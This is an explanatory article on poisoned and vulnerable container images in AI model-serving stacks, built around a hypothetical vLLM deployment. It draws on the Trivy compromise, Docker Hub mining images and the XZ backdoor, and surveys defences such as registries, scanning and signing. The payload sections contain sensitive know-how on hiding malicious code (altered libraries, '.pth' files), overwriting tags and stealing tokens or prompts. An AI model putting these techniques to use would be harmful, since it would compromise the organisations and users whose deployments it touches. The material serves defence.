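# Poisoned base container images in AI model deployment: the risk, and how registries, scanning and signing reduce it

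## What a container image is and what a model-serving image contains

A container is a program that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine and gives its own view of the file system. A container image is the packaged file system and start-up settings from which a container starts. Organisations that serve AI models usually ship them as container images, because a model server needs a particular combination of operating system files, GPU libraries and Python packages, and an image carries that combination from one machine to the next. Teams usually build an image by adding their own files to a base image that someone else has published. They then run everything in that base image, including any malware an attacker has slipped into it, next to their GPUs, model weights and users' prompts.

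Security specialists call this a software supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches the victim through something the victim installs willingly. Defences include choosing where to get images, scanning their contents, having publishers sign them, and checking them in the cluster just before they start. All of these depend on how images work.

### Layers, manifests, digests and tags

The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body, maintains the image format that Docker, Kubernetes and most other container tools share. An image in this format consists of layers, a configuration and a manifest.

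A layer is an archive containing part of the image's file system. The lowest layer might hold a minimal Ubuntu, the next the GPU libraries, and the next a Python interpreter. Each layer contains only changes to the layers beneath it, and inside the running container the stack appears as a single directory tree. A later layer can replace or hide a file from an earlier one, but the earlier layer, including that file, stays in the image exactly as its publisher made it.

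The configuration is a small text file that sets the command to run at start-up, the environment variables, the user account and the working directory. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification* illustrates the division with a Java program, whose libraries and dependencies go into layers, while the configuration holds the properties of the Linux process that will run it. The manifest lists the image's parts. OCI's *Image Manifest* limits each manifest to a single image, with one configuration and one set of layers. An index can point to several manifests, so that machines with ARM and Intel processors get the right variant under the same name.

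The parts of an image refer to each other by digest, a cryptographic hash (normally SHA-256) of a file's exact content. Changing one byte of the file changes its digest. OCI requires a digest wherever one part of an image refers to another, so the manifest contains the digests of the configuration and of every layer. The manifest's own digest therefore fixes the content of the configuration and layers too, and two people with the same image digest have the same image. A poisoned image also has a valid digest, so a valid digest doesn't show that the content is safe.

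People rarely type digests and instead use names such as `vllm/vllm-openai:latest`, where the part before the colon is a repository and the part after it is a tag. The repository sits on a registry, a server that stores and distributes images. Docker Hub is the best-known public registry; Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, counted about 12.7 million repositories there. A tag is a label that anyone with permission to push to the repository can usually move to a different image, so `latest` may refer to one image on Monday and another on Tuesday with no change in the name.

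### From pull to running process

Pulling an image means downloading it from a registry. A user of vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models, posted a log of a pull on the project's forum under the title *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version*. The log shows these steps for an NVIDIA base image tagged `12.6.1-devel-ubuntu20.04`:

1. The build tool looked up the tag on Docker Hub and received a digest, beginning 36d0e505.
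2. It fetched three small files, of 743 bytes, 2.63 kB and 18.60 kB. By their order and size these are the index, the manifest and the configuration.
3. It downloaded eleven layers, several at a time. The smallest was 184 bytes. Two of them, at 1.38 GB and 2.46 GB, made up nearly all of the total of about 3.9 GB.
4. It unpacked the layers in order from the bottom up. The whole operation took 130 seconds.

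During a download, the tool can check each file's digest against the expected one, and OCI recommends an error if they differ. This catches a layer altered in transit or on the registry's disk, but not an attacker who pushed a new manifest and moved the tag to it, because then every digest in the chain matches.

The log ends with a build, but a server also runs the image. On a cluster that uses Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines, an agent on the chosen machine has the image pulled, skipping any layers already on the disk. The container runtime then stacks the unpacked layers, puts an empty writable layer on top, applies the environment variables and user account from the configuration, and starts the command. No program from the image runs on that machine until this last step, so a check at any point before it can still keep a bad image from doing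 anything there.

### What a child image inherits

Developers usually describe an image in a build file, or Dockerfile, a list of instructions that a build tool carries out from top to bottom. The FROM line names the base. In its reference for these files Docker lets that line identify the base by tag or by digest; if it has neither, the build tool uses the tag "latest". Suppose that a publisher has built a base called `example/serving-base:1.0` from this file:

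```
FROM ubuntu:24.04
ENV MODEL_DIR=/models
COPY serve.sh /opt/serve.sh
ENTRYPOINT ["/opt/serve.sh"]
CMD ["--port", "8000"]
```

Another team builds a child image on it:

```
FROM example/serving-base:1.0
COPY settings.yaml /opt/settings.yaml
```

The second file is two lines long and adds one small layer, but the resulting image also contains all of Ubuntu's layers and the publisher's script. Every container started from the image has the variable MODEL_DIR. Because the team named no start command, the container runs `/opt/serve.sh --port 8000`, a script the team may never have opened.

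Writing its own start command gives a team only limited protection from a poisoned base image. In exec form, ENTRYPOINT sets the program to run and CMD sets its default arguments. If the team adds a new CMD but keeps the inherited ENTRYPOINT, the publisher's script still runs, with the new CMD as its arguments. If the team sets a new ENTRYPOINT, Docker clears the inherited CMD and the script no longer starts automatically. The team's program still relies on the shell, system libraries and interpreter from the base image.

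Code in the base can also run before deployment, while the team is building its own image. A RUN instruction in the child image's build file executes a command on the team's build machine, inside the file system assembled so far, so it uses the base's shell and tools. A publisher can also use the ONBUILD instruction to store commands in the base that run whenever somebody builds on it.

Inherited variables can decide what a build downloads. vLLM's build starts from an NVIDIA image that sets a variable called CUDA_VERSION (CUDA is NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs). Although no one intended harm, this inherited value ended up in the addresses for downloading PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath vLLM. Smith, in *[Docker] Add BUILDER_CUDA_VERSION to decouple build and runtime CUDA versions*, had to override it in the build stages so that the addresses pointed to the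 right version.

### The serving stack of a vLLM deployment

A hypothetical team wants to serve an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to its company's staff. It has a Kubernetes cluster with GPUs and has chosen vLLM, whose developers publish an official image on Docker Hub. The team also wants to handle audio, but the official image leaves out optional dependencies because of their licences. vLLM's *Using Docker* recommends a child image for this case, so the team writes a build file with a FROM line naming `vllm/vllm-openai:v0.11.0` and a RUN line that installs the audio packages.

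For the cluster, it adapts the sample deployment in vLLM's *Using Kubernetes*. The sample uses the official image under the tag "latest", requests one NVIDIA GPU, and attaches a storage volume. It takes an access token for Hugging Face, the main public host for model weights, from the cluster's secret store, and runs `vllm serve` with the name of a Mistral model. The server downloads the weights to the volume when it first starts. The `vllm serve` command replaces the image's own start command, but the shell that interprets it and the `vllm` program both come from the image. By default, the official image runs as root, the account with full rights inside the container.

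The serving stack is everything that runs to answer a request, from the operating system to the weights. The table lists the team's stack from the bottom up. The middle rows follow the copy of vLLM's build file in the forum post with the pull log. The user had edited that copy for a development build, and details differ between releases.

| Part of the stack | Publisher | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
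| Linux kernel and GPU driver | The machine's Linux distributor; NVIDIA | On the host machine, outside the image |
| Ubuntu system files | Canonical | Inside NVIDIA's base image |
| CUDA libraries and compilers | NVIDIA | Inside NVIDIA's base image |
| Python interpreter | The Python project, in packages from the deadsnakes archive | Install step in vLLM's build |
| Installers pip and uv | Python Packaging Authority; Astral | Downloads in vLLM's build |
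| PyTorch | PyTorch project | PyTorch's own package server |
| Other Python packages | Many separate maintainers | Public package indexes |
| Serving engine | vLLM project | vLLM's build |
| Audio packages | Their maintainers | The team's RUN line |
| Model weights | The model's developer | Download from Hugging Face to the volume |

The list of publishers is long and changes over time. In June 2026, vLLM's *Using Docker* named an NVIDIA image as the base for builds targeting NVIDIA's B300 systems; by August it named one from the PyTorch project. The vLLM project also runs its own package server, with a prebuilt package for every code change since version 0.5.3. A team that installs from this server gets new features early, along with unreleased code.

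The vLLM image includes compilers, which are unusual in a production server. In the forum thread *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?*, a user asked why. The reply was that several components, including Triton and FlashInfer, compile GPU code while the server runs, to suit the particular model and hardware, so they need NVIDIA's compiler and gcc. This makes it hard to follow the usual advice to remove build tools from a finished image, and an intruder in the container would have access to those tools too.

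The top and bottom rows of the table are both outside the image. The container uses the host's kernel, and a CUDA 13 image normally needs NVIDIA driver R580 or newer on the host. The weights are commonly loaded separately. AMD's *Example* for the open-weight model Kimi-K3, for instance, has a separate job download them to a volume. This keeps the image smaller and lets a team change models without rebuilding it, but neither the image's digest nor a scan of the image covers the weights. Code can also arrive with the weights, since the sample vLLM command includes the `--trust-remote-code` flag, which permits Python files from the model's repository to run in the server.

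### Poisoned images and vulnerable images

Any part of this stack can be vulnerable or poisoned. A vulnerable image contains software with known flaws that nobody put there on purpose. For example, Intel publishes a vLLM image for its own GPUs, and the notes for version 0.21.0 list one such flaw. vLLM depended on version 5.6.3 of the diskcache package, which had a flaw listed as CVE-2025-69872 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE), and the package's developers had not yet fixed it. A poisoned image contains code that somebody added to do harm, such as a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's GPUs or sends access tokens to the attacker.

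Known vulnerabilities are much more common in container images than known poisoning. Kapelinski and colleagues scanned the 52,895 Docker Hub repositories with the greatest reach, counting both their own downloads and those of images built on them, and found at least one known vulnerability in 96.3%. An earlier survey that they cite, by Liu and colleagues in 2020, found 42 malicious images among 2.2 million, or about one in 53,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the samples differ and the older survey relied on a single tool. A poisoned image also has to be recognised as malicious before it can be counted, whereas a vulnerable package can be identified by its version number.

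That difference determines which controls work. A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in an image and looks each one up in the catalogue. This works well for the diskcache case, but a malicious script that belongs to no package has no entry to match. A poisoned package may get its own CVE entry once it is discovered, and scanners can find it from then on. To protect against poisoning, a team has to use signatures and trusted registries to check who made the image and whether it is the one they released, and limit what a running container can reach.

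The remedies for vulnerable and poisoned images can conflict. Updating to the newest version is the standard fix for known flaws, but if an attacker has just taken over the publisher's account, the newest version is the poisoned one, and the teams that update fastest run it first. Pinning the base image to a digest avoids that version but leaves the old flaws in place. Poisoned code can also be more urgent. An attacker still has to find a way to reach a flaw in a vulnerable image, and many flaws are in code that a model server never calls. Poisoned code may run as soon as the container starts, so a team that discovers it has to assume that the attacker already has everything the container could read.

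### How much of an image comes from its base

Choosing the base carefully would solve most of the problem if most of an image came from its base. *ML in a Box* (Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much does. The study started with a catalogue of 31,066 Python machine-learning repositories and kept the public, recently maintained ones that covered a whole pipeline from collecting data to making predictions. Removing teaching material left 625 projects with at least one build file. A language model then screened out build files unrelated to machine learning, and a manual review removed 81 more, leaving 1,993 files from 392 projects.

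Four of the researchers sorted these files into five roles. Two people independently labelled a quarter of the main batch, and their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then tried to build the last version of every file except the templates, three times each, on a single workstation.

| Role | Purpose | Build files | Median image size | Base's share of size |
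|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Serves a trained model as a long-running process | 632 | 1.72 GB | 16.4% |
| Sandbox | Interactive workspace for developers | 581 | 7.93 GB | 18.5% |
| Training | Runs training or fine-tuning jobs | 307 | 17.25 GB | 20.8% |
| Infrastructure | Sets up and manages clusters and build pipelines | 283 | 1.50 GB | 18.6% |
| Template | Pattern to copy and adapt | 190 | Not built | Not built |

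The inference median is a poor guide to the size of the invented team's image. In *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?*, a forum user reports a vLLM image more than seven times the median size, and people who replied name CUDA and PyTorch as the main causes. Many of the inference images in the study presumably serve much smaller models, some without a GPU, though the largest image was 34.9 GB.

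The base's share is steadier, between 16% and 21% in every role. RUN instructions, which in these files mostly install software, add most of the rest. In inference images, the median RUN layer was 228 MB, compared with 127 MB for layers of copied files such as code and models. Most of a typical image is therefore downloaded from package servers during the build. Jebari and colleagues found that 43.4% of the code changes in the history of inference images would trigger a rebuild. They estimated that a typical rebuild repeats about 70% of the work, based on the order of the instructions and without running the old builds. Each repeated install step can fetch newer software than the last one did, unless the build file fixes the versions.

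Of the 1,803 files that the researchers tried to build, 1,064 (59%) failed, so the sizes in the table describe only the 739 that succeeded. These were public projects of varying upkeep, and a company that builds its image every week should do better. Still, the failure rate is a reason not to treat a build file as a record of what an image contains. The file lists what to fetch, and what the package servers offer changes over time. The forum user with the pull log downloaded NVIDIA's base intact, but in the next step one of Ubuntu's package servers did not answer, and the build stopped because it could not find a package. A failure like this would delay a team that had to replace a bad base quickly.

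The base's share of an image's size is an imperfect measure of its risk. A malicious start-up script takes up only a few kilobytes, but in the base it would reach every image built on top, however carefully the team chose the other four fifths. The share also depends on which image counts as the base. The invented team's FROM line names the vLLM image, so nearly everything in the team's image counts as base, and the team adds only a few audio packages. The vLLM project itself started from NVIDIA's image and installed Python, PyTorch and the rest on top. A clean base is necessary at each of these levels but not sufficient. A clean NVIDIA image would not have kept a malicious Python package out of vLLM's build, and a clean vLLM image does not protect against a bad audio package or bad weights.

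## How malicious code gets into an image and what it does there

In the documented cases of poisoned images, attackers took over a real publisher's account, uploaded their own images under familiar names, or poisoned software that publishers included in their images. Attackers can also poison a Python package that an image installs during its build, as they did in March 2026 with LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. GitLab cites the LiteLLM advisories in its entry on the Trivy compromise.

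### A stolen account: Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source program that scans images for known flaws. Aqua Security maintains it and publishes it as a container image. Organisations run this image in their CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that build, test and release software. These pipelines usually hold tokens for fetching source code and pushing finished images, so malicious code in Trivy could collect credentials from many organisations at once.

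The attackers gained access weeks before any malicious image appeared. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), they exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation in late February and extracted a privileged access token. The maintainers disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a valid token could have copied the new secrets, according to the GitHub advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

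The timeline below combines times from the advisory with those in Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, about 17:43 | Attackers push a malicious version 0.69.4 to Trivy's GitHub repository, which starts the release pipeline |
| 19 March, 18:24 | The malicious image reaches Docker Hub under the tags 0.69.4 and "latest" |
| 19 March, 22:20 | Aqua deletes the 0.69.4 image from Docker Hub |
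| 20 March, 03:26 | Attackers point "latest" to malicious content again |
| 22 March, 15:43 | Attackers start pushing images tagged 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 to Docker Hub and move "latest" once more |
| 23 March, 01:26 | Aqua deletes both images |

The attackers published version 0.69.4 through Aqua's own release pipeline. They pushed a change that made the pipeline download malicious source files from a lookalike domain, switched off a validation step, and tagged the change as a new version. The pipeline then built the release and sent it to three container registries and several other download channels. The attackers pushed 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 straight to Docker Hub, using separately stolen credentials.

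Docker Hub accepted all of these pushes because it checks whether a push comes with valid credentials for the repository, and these did. Docker calls the pushes indistinguishable from Aqua's normal activity. The tags also looked normal, since an ordinary release adds a version number and moves "latest" to it. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, reported that the later images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, had no matching release on GitHub, unlike a normal release. Checking for a matching release would have missed 0.69.4, which did have one. The advisory's list of malicious images includes a signature entry for 0.69.4, which suggests that the pipeline signed the malicious image as it would any other.

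Vulnerability scanning could not have caught the images in time either. The US National Vulnerability Database published its entry for the malicious releases, CVE-2026-33634, at 22:16 on 23 March, nearly 21 hours after Aqua deleted the last two images.

GitHub and Docker disagree about how long "latest" was dangerous. GitHub lists two windows of exposure for the images, about three hours on 19 March and about ten hours from the afternoon of 22 March. Docker treats the whole period from 18:24 on 19 March to 01:36 on 23 March as affected, because of the re-pointing on 20 March. They therefore differ on whether a team that pulled "latest" on 21 March was compromised. Acting on the longer window is sensible, since a false alarm only means changing passwords. According to GitHub's advisory, users who had pinned the image to a digest were not affected, and both GitHub and Docker treat version 0.69.3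 as clean.

Suppose the invented team's pipeline ran Trivy's "latest" image on the evening of 22 March to check its vLLM image before pushing it to the company's private registry. The scan would probably have looked normal. Aqua Security says the 0.69.4 program started the real scanner alongside the stealer, and Burckhardt found traces of the same stealer in the later images. The attacker would then have had the pipeline's registry token and could have used it to push a poisoned vLLM image under the team's name. Compromising one publisher can thus give an attacker the credentials to compromise another.

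A precise version tag would not have protected the team from an attacker with push rights. In April 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to poison KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx. They overwrote existing version tags as well as "latest", according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026). The team's FROM line names `vllm/vllm-openai:v0.11.0`, and anyone who could push to that repository could overwrite that tag too.

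Some registries accept a malicious push without stolen credentials. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private registries exposed on the internet by misconfiguration, and about 70% of them let outsiders write as well as read. Images in these registries contained over 1,000 different AI models. PromptRiskDB's *Container Registry* reproduces an entry on this technique from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry describes an attacker pushing a manipulated image over an existing name or tag, which the victim's staff or pipelines then pull. It lists the Trend Micro work as an exercise. The researchers showed that outsiders could have replaced the images, but did not report that anyone had.

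### Images with familiar names

Anyone can open a Docker Hub account and upload an image called `nginx` or `python`. Its full name then differs from the official image's only in the publisher's name in front. *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub* (Morag, 2025) describes a group of 64 such images. Morag, who works for the security company Flare, found them by searching an index of files inside Docker Hub images for "xmrig", a common cryptocurrency-mining program.

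The 64 images went up on Docker Hub between June and September 2021 and were still there when Morag wrote in December 2025. Each had a random-looking publisher name followed by the name of a well-known product, such as MySQL, Redis, Jenkins or Python. All were between 313 and 316 MB, whatever product they were supposed to contain. Each contained a minimal Ubuntu-like system and a mining program, which the image's start command launched. Together the images had 6,498,377 pulls and no stars, Docker Hub's equivalent of likes.

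The more recent group is smaller and aimed more directly at machine-learning developers. Its ten images have names such as `ai-train`, `tensor-train-vis` and `predict`, and had 31,462 pulls in total. A start-up script launches the mining program together with Tor, a network that hides where traffic is going. The mining program's name is similar to the image's, so `predict` might pass for a prediction service in a list of running processes.

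One automated system can pull the same image thousands of times, so 6.5 million pulls does not mean 6.5 million deceived users. Morag takes the lack of stars and documentation as a sign of automated or deceptive use. Some of the pulls may also have come from the attackers themselves. Morag's investigation began with another mining image, `renegadefuel/renegadefuel`, which attackers were installing on machines whose owners had left Docker's control interface open to the internet. That kind of attack doesn't depend on anyone mistaking the image for a legitimate one, and the attackers use Docker Hub only as free storage. In that case, the familiar product names might only keep a busy administrator from noticing the container.

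The income from the newer group also suggests a modest number of victims. Morag traced ten Monero cryptocurrency wallets and estimated total earnings of $5,200 to $6,300, based on payments over about four months. That averages less than 20 cents per pull, though Morag sees the regular payouts as a sign of a long-running, industrial-scale operation.

Someone on the invented team might search for an image with vLLM and audio support already installed and take one from an unknown account, or copy a deployment file from a tutorial without checking the image name. Both are bigger risks than accidentally typing a random publisher name, which is unlikely.

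### Poison inherited from upstream

A publisher can also distribute malicious code unknowingly. A developer using the name Jia Tan spent two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and then inserted a backdoor. By the time it was discovered in March 2024, Debian, Fedora and openSUSE had distributed packages containing it. Any image built with those packages also contained the backdoor.

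More than a year later, the security company Binarly tested a malware detector on nearly 15 TB of Docker images. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor. The ten with tags were all dated 11 March 2024 and came from Debian's testing and unstable lines. Binarly then searched for images built on these, which brought the total to more than 35. They included eight tags of `makepad/opencv`, an image for the computer-vision library OpenCV. Two of those tags were still the newest versions available. Binarly also found the backdoor in an image for running GitHub build jobs and one containing security tools.

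The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has no way to look up which images use a given base, so Binarly compiled a list of likely repositories by hand and with Google searches. It checked only Debian images and the images built directly on them.

Binarly asked the Debian maintainers to remove the 12 images, and they declined. Judging by Binarly's reply, they argued that people should be using up-to-date images anyway. Binarly agreed with that advice but said that a public image with a backdoor reachable over the network is still a significant risk. It conceded that the practical danger is limited, because an attacker needs the backdoor's secret key and the container has to run an SSH server, the program for remote logins, that the attacker can reach. A model server normally doesn't need an SSH server.

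The maintainers' argument is good for new projects, since few people start from a dated test release of Debian. Their advice is less useful to people who inherit the layer without knowing it. Someone who pulls `makepad/opencv` sees an OpenCV version number but not the Debian build underneath. Pinning to a digest makes this worse, because it keeps a team on the same base even after someone discovers that it is poisoned.

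How far an inherited problem can spread depends on the image it starts in. `alpine`, a very small Linux base image, had 11.8 billion pulls of its own, and Kapelinski and colleagues estimated that images built on its layers had about 71 billion more. Malicious code in a popular image can spread through tools as well as base layers. A search for "trivy" on Docker Hub returns thousands of images, and Burckhardt warned that any rebuilt automatically during the attack could have included the malicious program.

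### How a payload starts

The payload, the harmful part of a poisoned image, has no effect until something runs it. The simplest way to get it run is to make it the image's start command, as in Flare's mining images. This method is also the easiest for a team to disable by accident, as the invented team would by running `vllm serve` instead.

An attacker can avoid this problem by replacing a program that people use. The poisoned Trivy image contained a modified `trivy` program, which ran whenever somebody started a scan. Similarly, an attacker who modified the `vllm` program, or the shell that starts it, could run malicious code on the invented team's system even though the team sets its own start command. The modified program also has to keep working, or users will investigate. The Trivy attackers ensured this in the related GitHub Action (a packaged pipeline step) too. Aqua Security found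 that its script stole credentials before running the normal scan.

An altered library runs inside any program that loads it. In XZ Utils, the attacker changed `liblzma`, a compression library that the SSH server loads on some systems. The attacker replaced two small functions that normally choose the fastest version of a checksum routine for the machine's processor. The replacements ran as the library loaded and began a chain of steps that redirected three functions the SSH server uses to handle login keys. An attacker with the right key could then use the backdoor. The SSH program's own file was unchanged, so comparing it with a clean copy would not have revealed the backdoor. In a model-serving stack, an altered CUDA or PyTorch library would similarly run in the same process as the model.

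Malicious code can also hide in the files Python reads at startup, which matters for vLLM because it is largely a Python program. When the Python interpreter starts, it reads any file ending in `.pth` in its packages directory. These files mainly list directories where Python should look for packages, but a line beginning with `import` can execute code. A malicious `.pth` file in a base image would run every time a Python process started in the container, even if no program used the package that came with it. The Trivy, Flare and Binarly reports do not describe this method in the images they cover, so its use in poisoned base images is a possibility inferred from how Python works.

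An image with no malicious program in it can still do harm if the user starts it with the wrong options. Liu, Ji and colleagues showed this with their own images in *Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub* (2020). The image's description on Docker Hub recommended a start command that gave the container access to a folder on the host, and a short script using ordinary tools then copied the folder to an online repository. Docker Hub accepted the images without objection. The researchers then removed the dangerous options and ran the attacks only on their own machines.

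They also surveyed 106 security researchers and software engineers, and nearly 90% said they ran the commands that developers recommended without checking what the commands did. The respondents were the study team's colleagues and classmates, so the exact percentage isn't reliable, but the habit is familiar. On Kubernetes, the equivalent is copying a sample deployment file along with all its permissions.

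### What a payload takes

The table separates what the known payloads have done from what similar code could do in the invented team's deployment.

| Target | Observed in poisoned images | Possible in the vLLM deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Mining programs, mostly for Monero | Mining on the server's processors or GPUs |
| Credentials | Trivy's stealer took cloud, registry, SSH and Kubernetes credentials | Theft of the Hugging Face token and the container's Kubernetes token |
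| Remote access | The XZ backdoor was present, with no report of its use in these images | A hidden way into the container |
| Prompts and answers | Not reported in these cases | Copying them as the server handles them |
| Model weights | Not reported in these cases | Copying or altering the files on the volume |

Cryptocurrency mining is the most common payload by number of images. In January 2026 the security company Qualys published an analysis of more than 2,500 confirmed malicious images on Docker Hub, 70% of which were mining images (Gadhave, *How Public Container Registries Have Become a Silent Risk Multiplier*). The rest contained trojans, backdoors, ransomware and other types of malware. More than 85% of the mining images mined Monero, whose algorithm suits ordinary processors, so the typical miner would use a GPU server's CPUs and could leave its GPUs alone. Malware that mines on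 GPUs is technically straightforward, and a few of the other currencies on Qualys's list have been mined that way, but the counts are not evidence that attackers target GPU clusters in particular.

A miner is also fairly easy to notice, because it slows the server down and raises the electricity or cloud bill. Credential theft can take seconds and leave no such trace. The malicious Trivy program collected environment variables, searched the file system for stored credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that misspelt Aqua Security's name. If that failed, it tried to use a stolen GitHub token to create a repository and upload the data there. A company that blocked unknown domains but allowed GitHub could still have lost its secrets this way.

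Much of what the stealer looked for would be accessible from a model server. The invented team passes its Hugging Face token to the server as an environment variable, and Kubernetes by default puts a token for its own API in every container. The related malware in the GitHub Action also queried the internal addresses where machines on Amazon's cloud get temporary credentials. A stolen read-only Hugging Face token would expose the company's private models, and one with write access could also let the attacker replace the models the company publishes there.

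How much the attacker gains also depends on how the container runs. Many people give the Trivy container access to the host's Docker control socket so that it can scan images there. Docker advises anyone who did so with a poisoned version to treat the whole host as compromised, because a container can use the socket to control the host.

Malware in an image could steal prompts the same way the malware in the GitHub Action stole secrets from GitHub's build machines, by reading the memory of the process that held them. A vLLM server keeps users' prompts and its own answers in memory as plain text, even if they are encrypted on the network, so an altered library inside the server process could read them directly. If a company's staff paste contracts or source code into the model, the prompts may be worth more than anything else in the container. The library could also read the API keys that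 clients send with each request if the team has set up access control.

The weights matter less in this example because anyone can download an open-weight model, though they would matter if the team had fine-tuned the model on confidential data. Copying them is also conspicuous, since the files may total hundreds of gigabytes. Altering them could be more useful to an attacker. According to MITRE's entry, a compromised image may contain a manipulated model, and code in the team's container could also change the files on the storage volume. Removing the image would not undo that change, because deleting a container discards its writable layer but leaves the volume, and the next clean container would load the altered weights.

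### How common poisoned images are

Estimates of the share of poisoned images vary by a factor of almost fifty, mainly because researchers looked at different images and counted different things as malicious.

Liu and colleagues' totals imply a rate of one malicious image in 53,000, which is too low because they checked only a small part of their collection for malware. They examined the latest image from each of 147 official repositories, the latest images from the 10,000 most popular community repositories, and 10,000 more drawn from the rest. From each image they extracted the program that starts first and any programs it launches. They treated a program as suspicious if at least five antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, then ran the suspicious programs in an isolated container to see what they did. They found 17 malicious images, or about one in 1,200. A follow-up search among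 images from the same repositories and developers found another 25.

| Study | Images checked | Method | Malicious images | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | 20,147 in the main sample | Antivirus check of start-up programs, then a test run | 17 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Prevasio, 2020 | 4 million | Ran every image in isolation and scanned its files | 6,432 "malicious or potentially harmful" | 1 in 600 |
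| Sysdig, 2022 | More than 250,000 unverified Linux images | Scan for several kinds of harmful content | 1,652 | 1 in 150 |
| Qualys, 2026 | More than 34,000 | Image analysis | About 4% linked to mining | 1 in 25 |

The rates do not show a trend, even though they rise from year to year, because the studies counted different things. Prevasio (2020) included images that were only potentially harmful. The security company Sysdig left out verified publishers, and its findings included many embedded secrets, such as passwords left in an image (CNCF, *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650 malicious containers in public Docker Hub*). A publisher may leave a secret in an image by mistake, which does not mean the image is poisoned.

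The Qualys figure is the most recent and the hardest to interpret, because Gadhave does not explain how the company chose its images. They were not a random sample of Docker Hub, since nearly 60% had fewer than 1,000 pulls, while Kapelinski and colleagues found that 95% of repositories did. The 2,500 confirmed malicious images also do not seem to be a subset of the 34,000, because 70% of the 2,500 (1,750) were mining images, compared with 4% of the 34,000 (1,360). Dividing 2,500 by 34,000 would therefore give a meaningless rate.

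Dr. Docker, a 2025 study on which Kapelinski and colleagues based part of their method, mapped which images build on which, selected influential ones, and scanned 33,952 of them for five classes of threat. This sample is more useful than a random draw from millions of abandoned uploads because it is closer to what people actually run. But the malware verdicts came from a corporate antivirus product, so other researchers cannot fully reproduce them with open tools. The larger survey by Kapelinski and colleagues used six open-source scanners, none of them a malware scanner, so it gives no count of poisoned images.

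All these methods miss some malicious code. Checking start-up programs, as Liu and colleagues did, will find a miner in the start command but miss an altered library. They found that all the malicious programs in the main sample were the first to start, but this may partly reflect where they looked. They also could not detect an image that downloads its malware after starting. They found nothing malicious in the official repositories, which include Debian's. Binarly later found the XZ backdoor in Debian's repository, using a detector built for that type of tampering.

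Gadhave suggests low pull counts and unpronounceable names as warning signs. Unpronounceable names fit Flare's older group well, but pull counts are much less reliable. The 64 images averaged about 100,000 pulls each, more than 99% of Docker Hub repositories have, and a great many harmless images have hardly any.

Even an accurate rate for all of Docker Hub would be of little use in estimating the hypothetical team's risk, because the team does not choose images at random. 113 repositories account for 60.6% of all recorded pulls, and a team that sticks to well-known publishers will rarely come across the mining images that dominate the counts. It is still exposed to an attack like the one on Trivy, which added only a handful of images to a registry of millions but reached people who had chosen the right publisher and typed the right name.

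## Choosing a base image and controlling which registries are used

A team that chooses a base image also chooses whose accounts and build systems it depends on. If it runs a private registry as well, it can decide when a change by one of those publishers reaches its cluster. The hypothetical vLLM team could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the requirements: the GPUs and driver on the host machines, a vLLM version that supports the model, and the audio packages.
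2. Find the images that meet them, and compare how the publishers patch, sign and retire their images.
3. Scan the best candidate and run the real model on it.
4. Copy that image to a private registry, record its digest, and have the build machines and the cluster pull only from there.
5. Agree on how later versions get in, including urgent ones.

### The candidates

The team could start from a bare operating system image such as the official `ubuntu:24.04`, which is only tens of megabytes and has packages maintained by Canonical. But the team would have to install the GPU libraries, PyTorch and vLLM itself, and rebuild the stack whenever one of them needed a fix. *Fork of vLLM for CVE fixes* describes moving vLLM from Ubuntu to Rocky Linux, another free distribution, and reports that the full version takes about 20 hours to build. The slim version builds faster but doesn't support NVIDIA's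 Blackwell GPUs. Such a long build is a serious drawback when a team has to replace a bad base image.

NVIDIA's CUDA images include the GPU libraries. NVIDIA publishes a "base" version with only the CUDA runtime, a "runtime" version that adds mathematics libraries and NCCL (which GPUs use to exchange data), and a "devel" version that adds compilers. It updates supported tags "periodically" to fix known flaws but gives no schedule. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *CVE Patching and Release Cycle for nvidia/cuda Ubuntu-based Images* counted a new version about every couple of months, and scanned one image and found several medium- and low-severity flaws that came from Ubuntu.

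NVIDIA deletes old CUDA images from Docker Hub and its own registry. Under its *NEW: Cuda Image Support Policy* (2022), support for an image ends when support for the matching driver ends, and NVIDIA removes the image's tags six months later. CUDA 11.7.1, for example, was due to lose support in May 2023. A build file that names a deleted image stops working, so a team that depends on an old image needs its own copy.

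NVIDIA's registry, NGC, also offers finished images for particular frameworks, including vLLM. NVIDIA releases the vLLM image monthly, according to its *vLLM Release Notes*. The compressed download for Intel and AMD processors grew from 5.51 GB in December 2025 to 9.46 GB in July 2026, according to the tag list for NVIDIA's *vLLM* image. The image can lag behind the vLLM project. In *Please fix the official nvidia/vllm docker container*, a user complained that the newest image still had vLLM 0.11, and the reply was that NVIDIA seemed to prefer stability to the latest features. By July 2026 the image had reached vLLM 0.24.0, according to NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07*.

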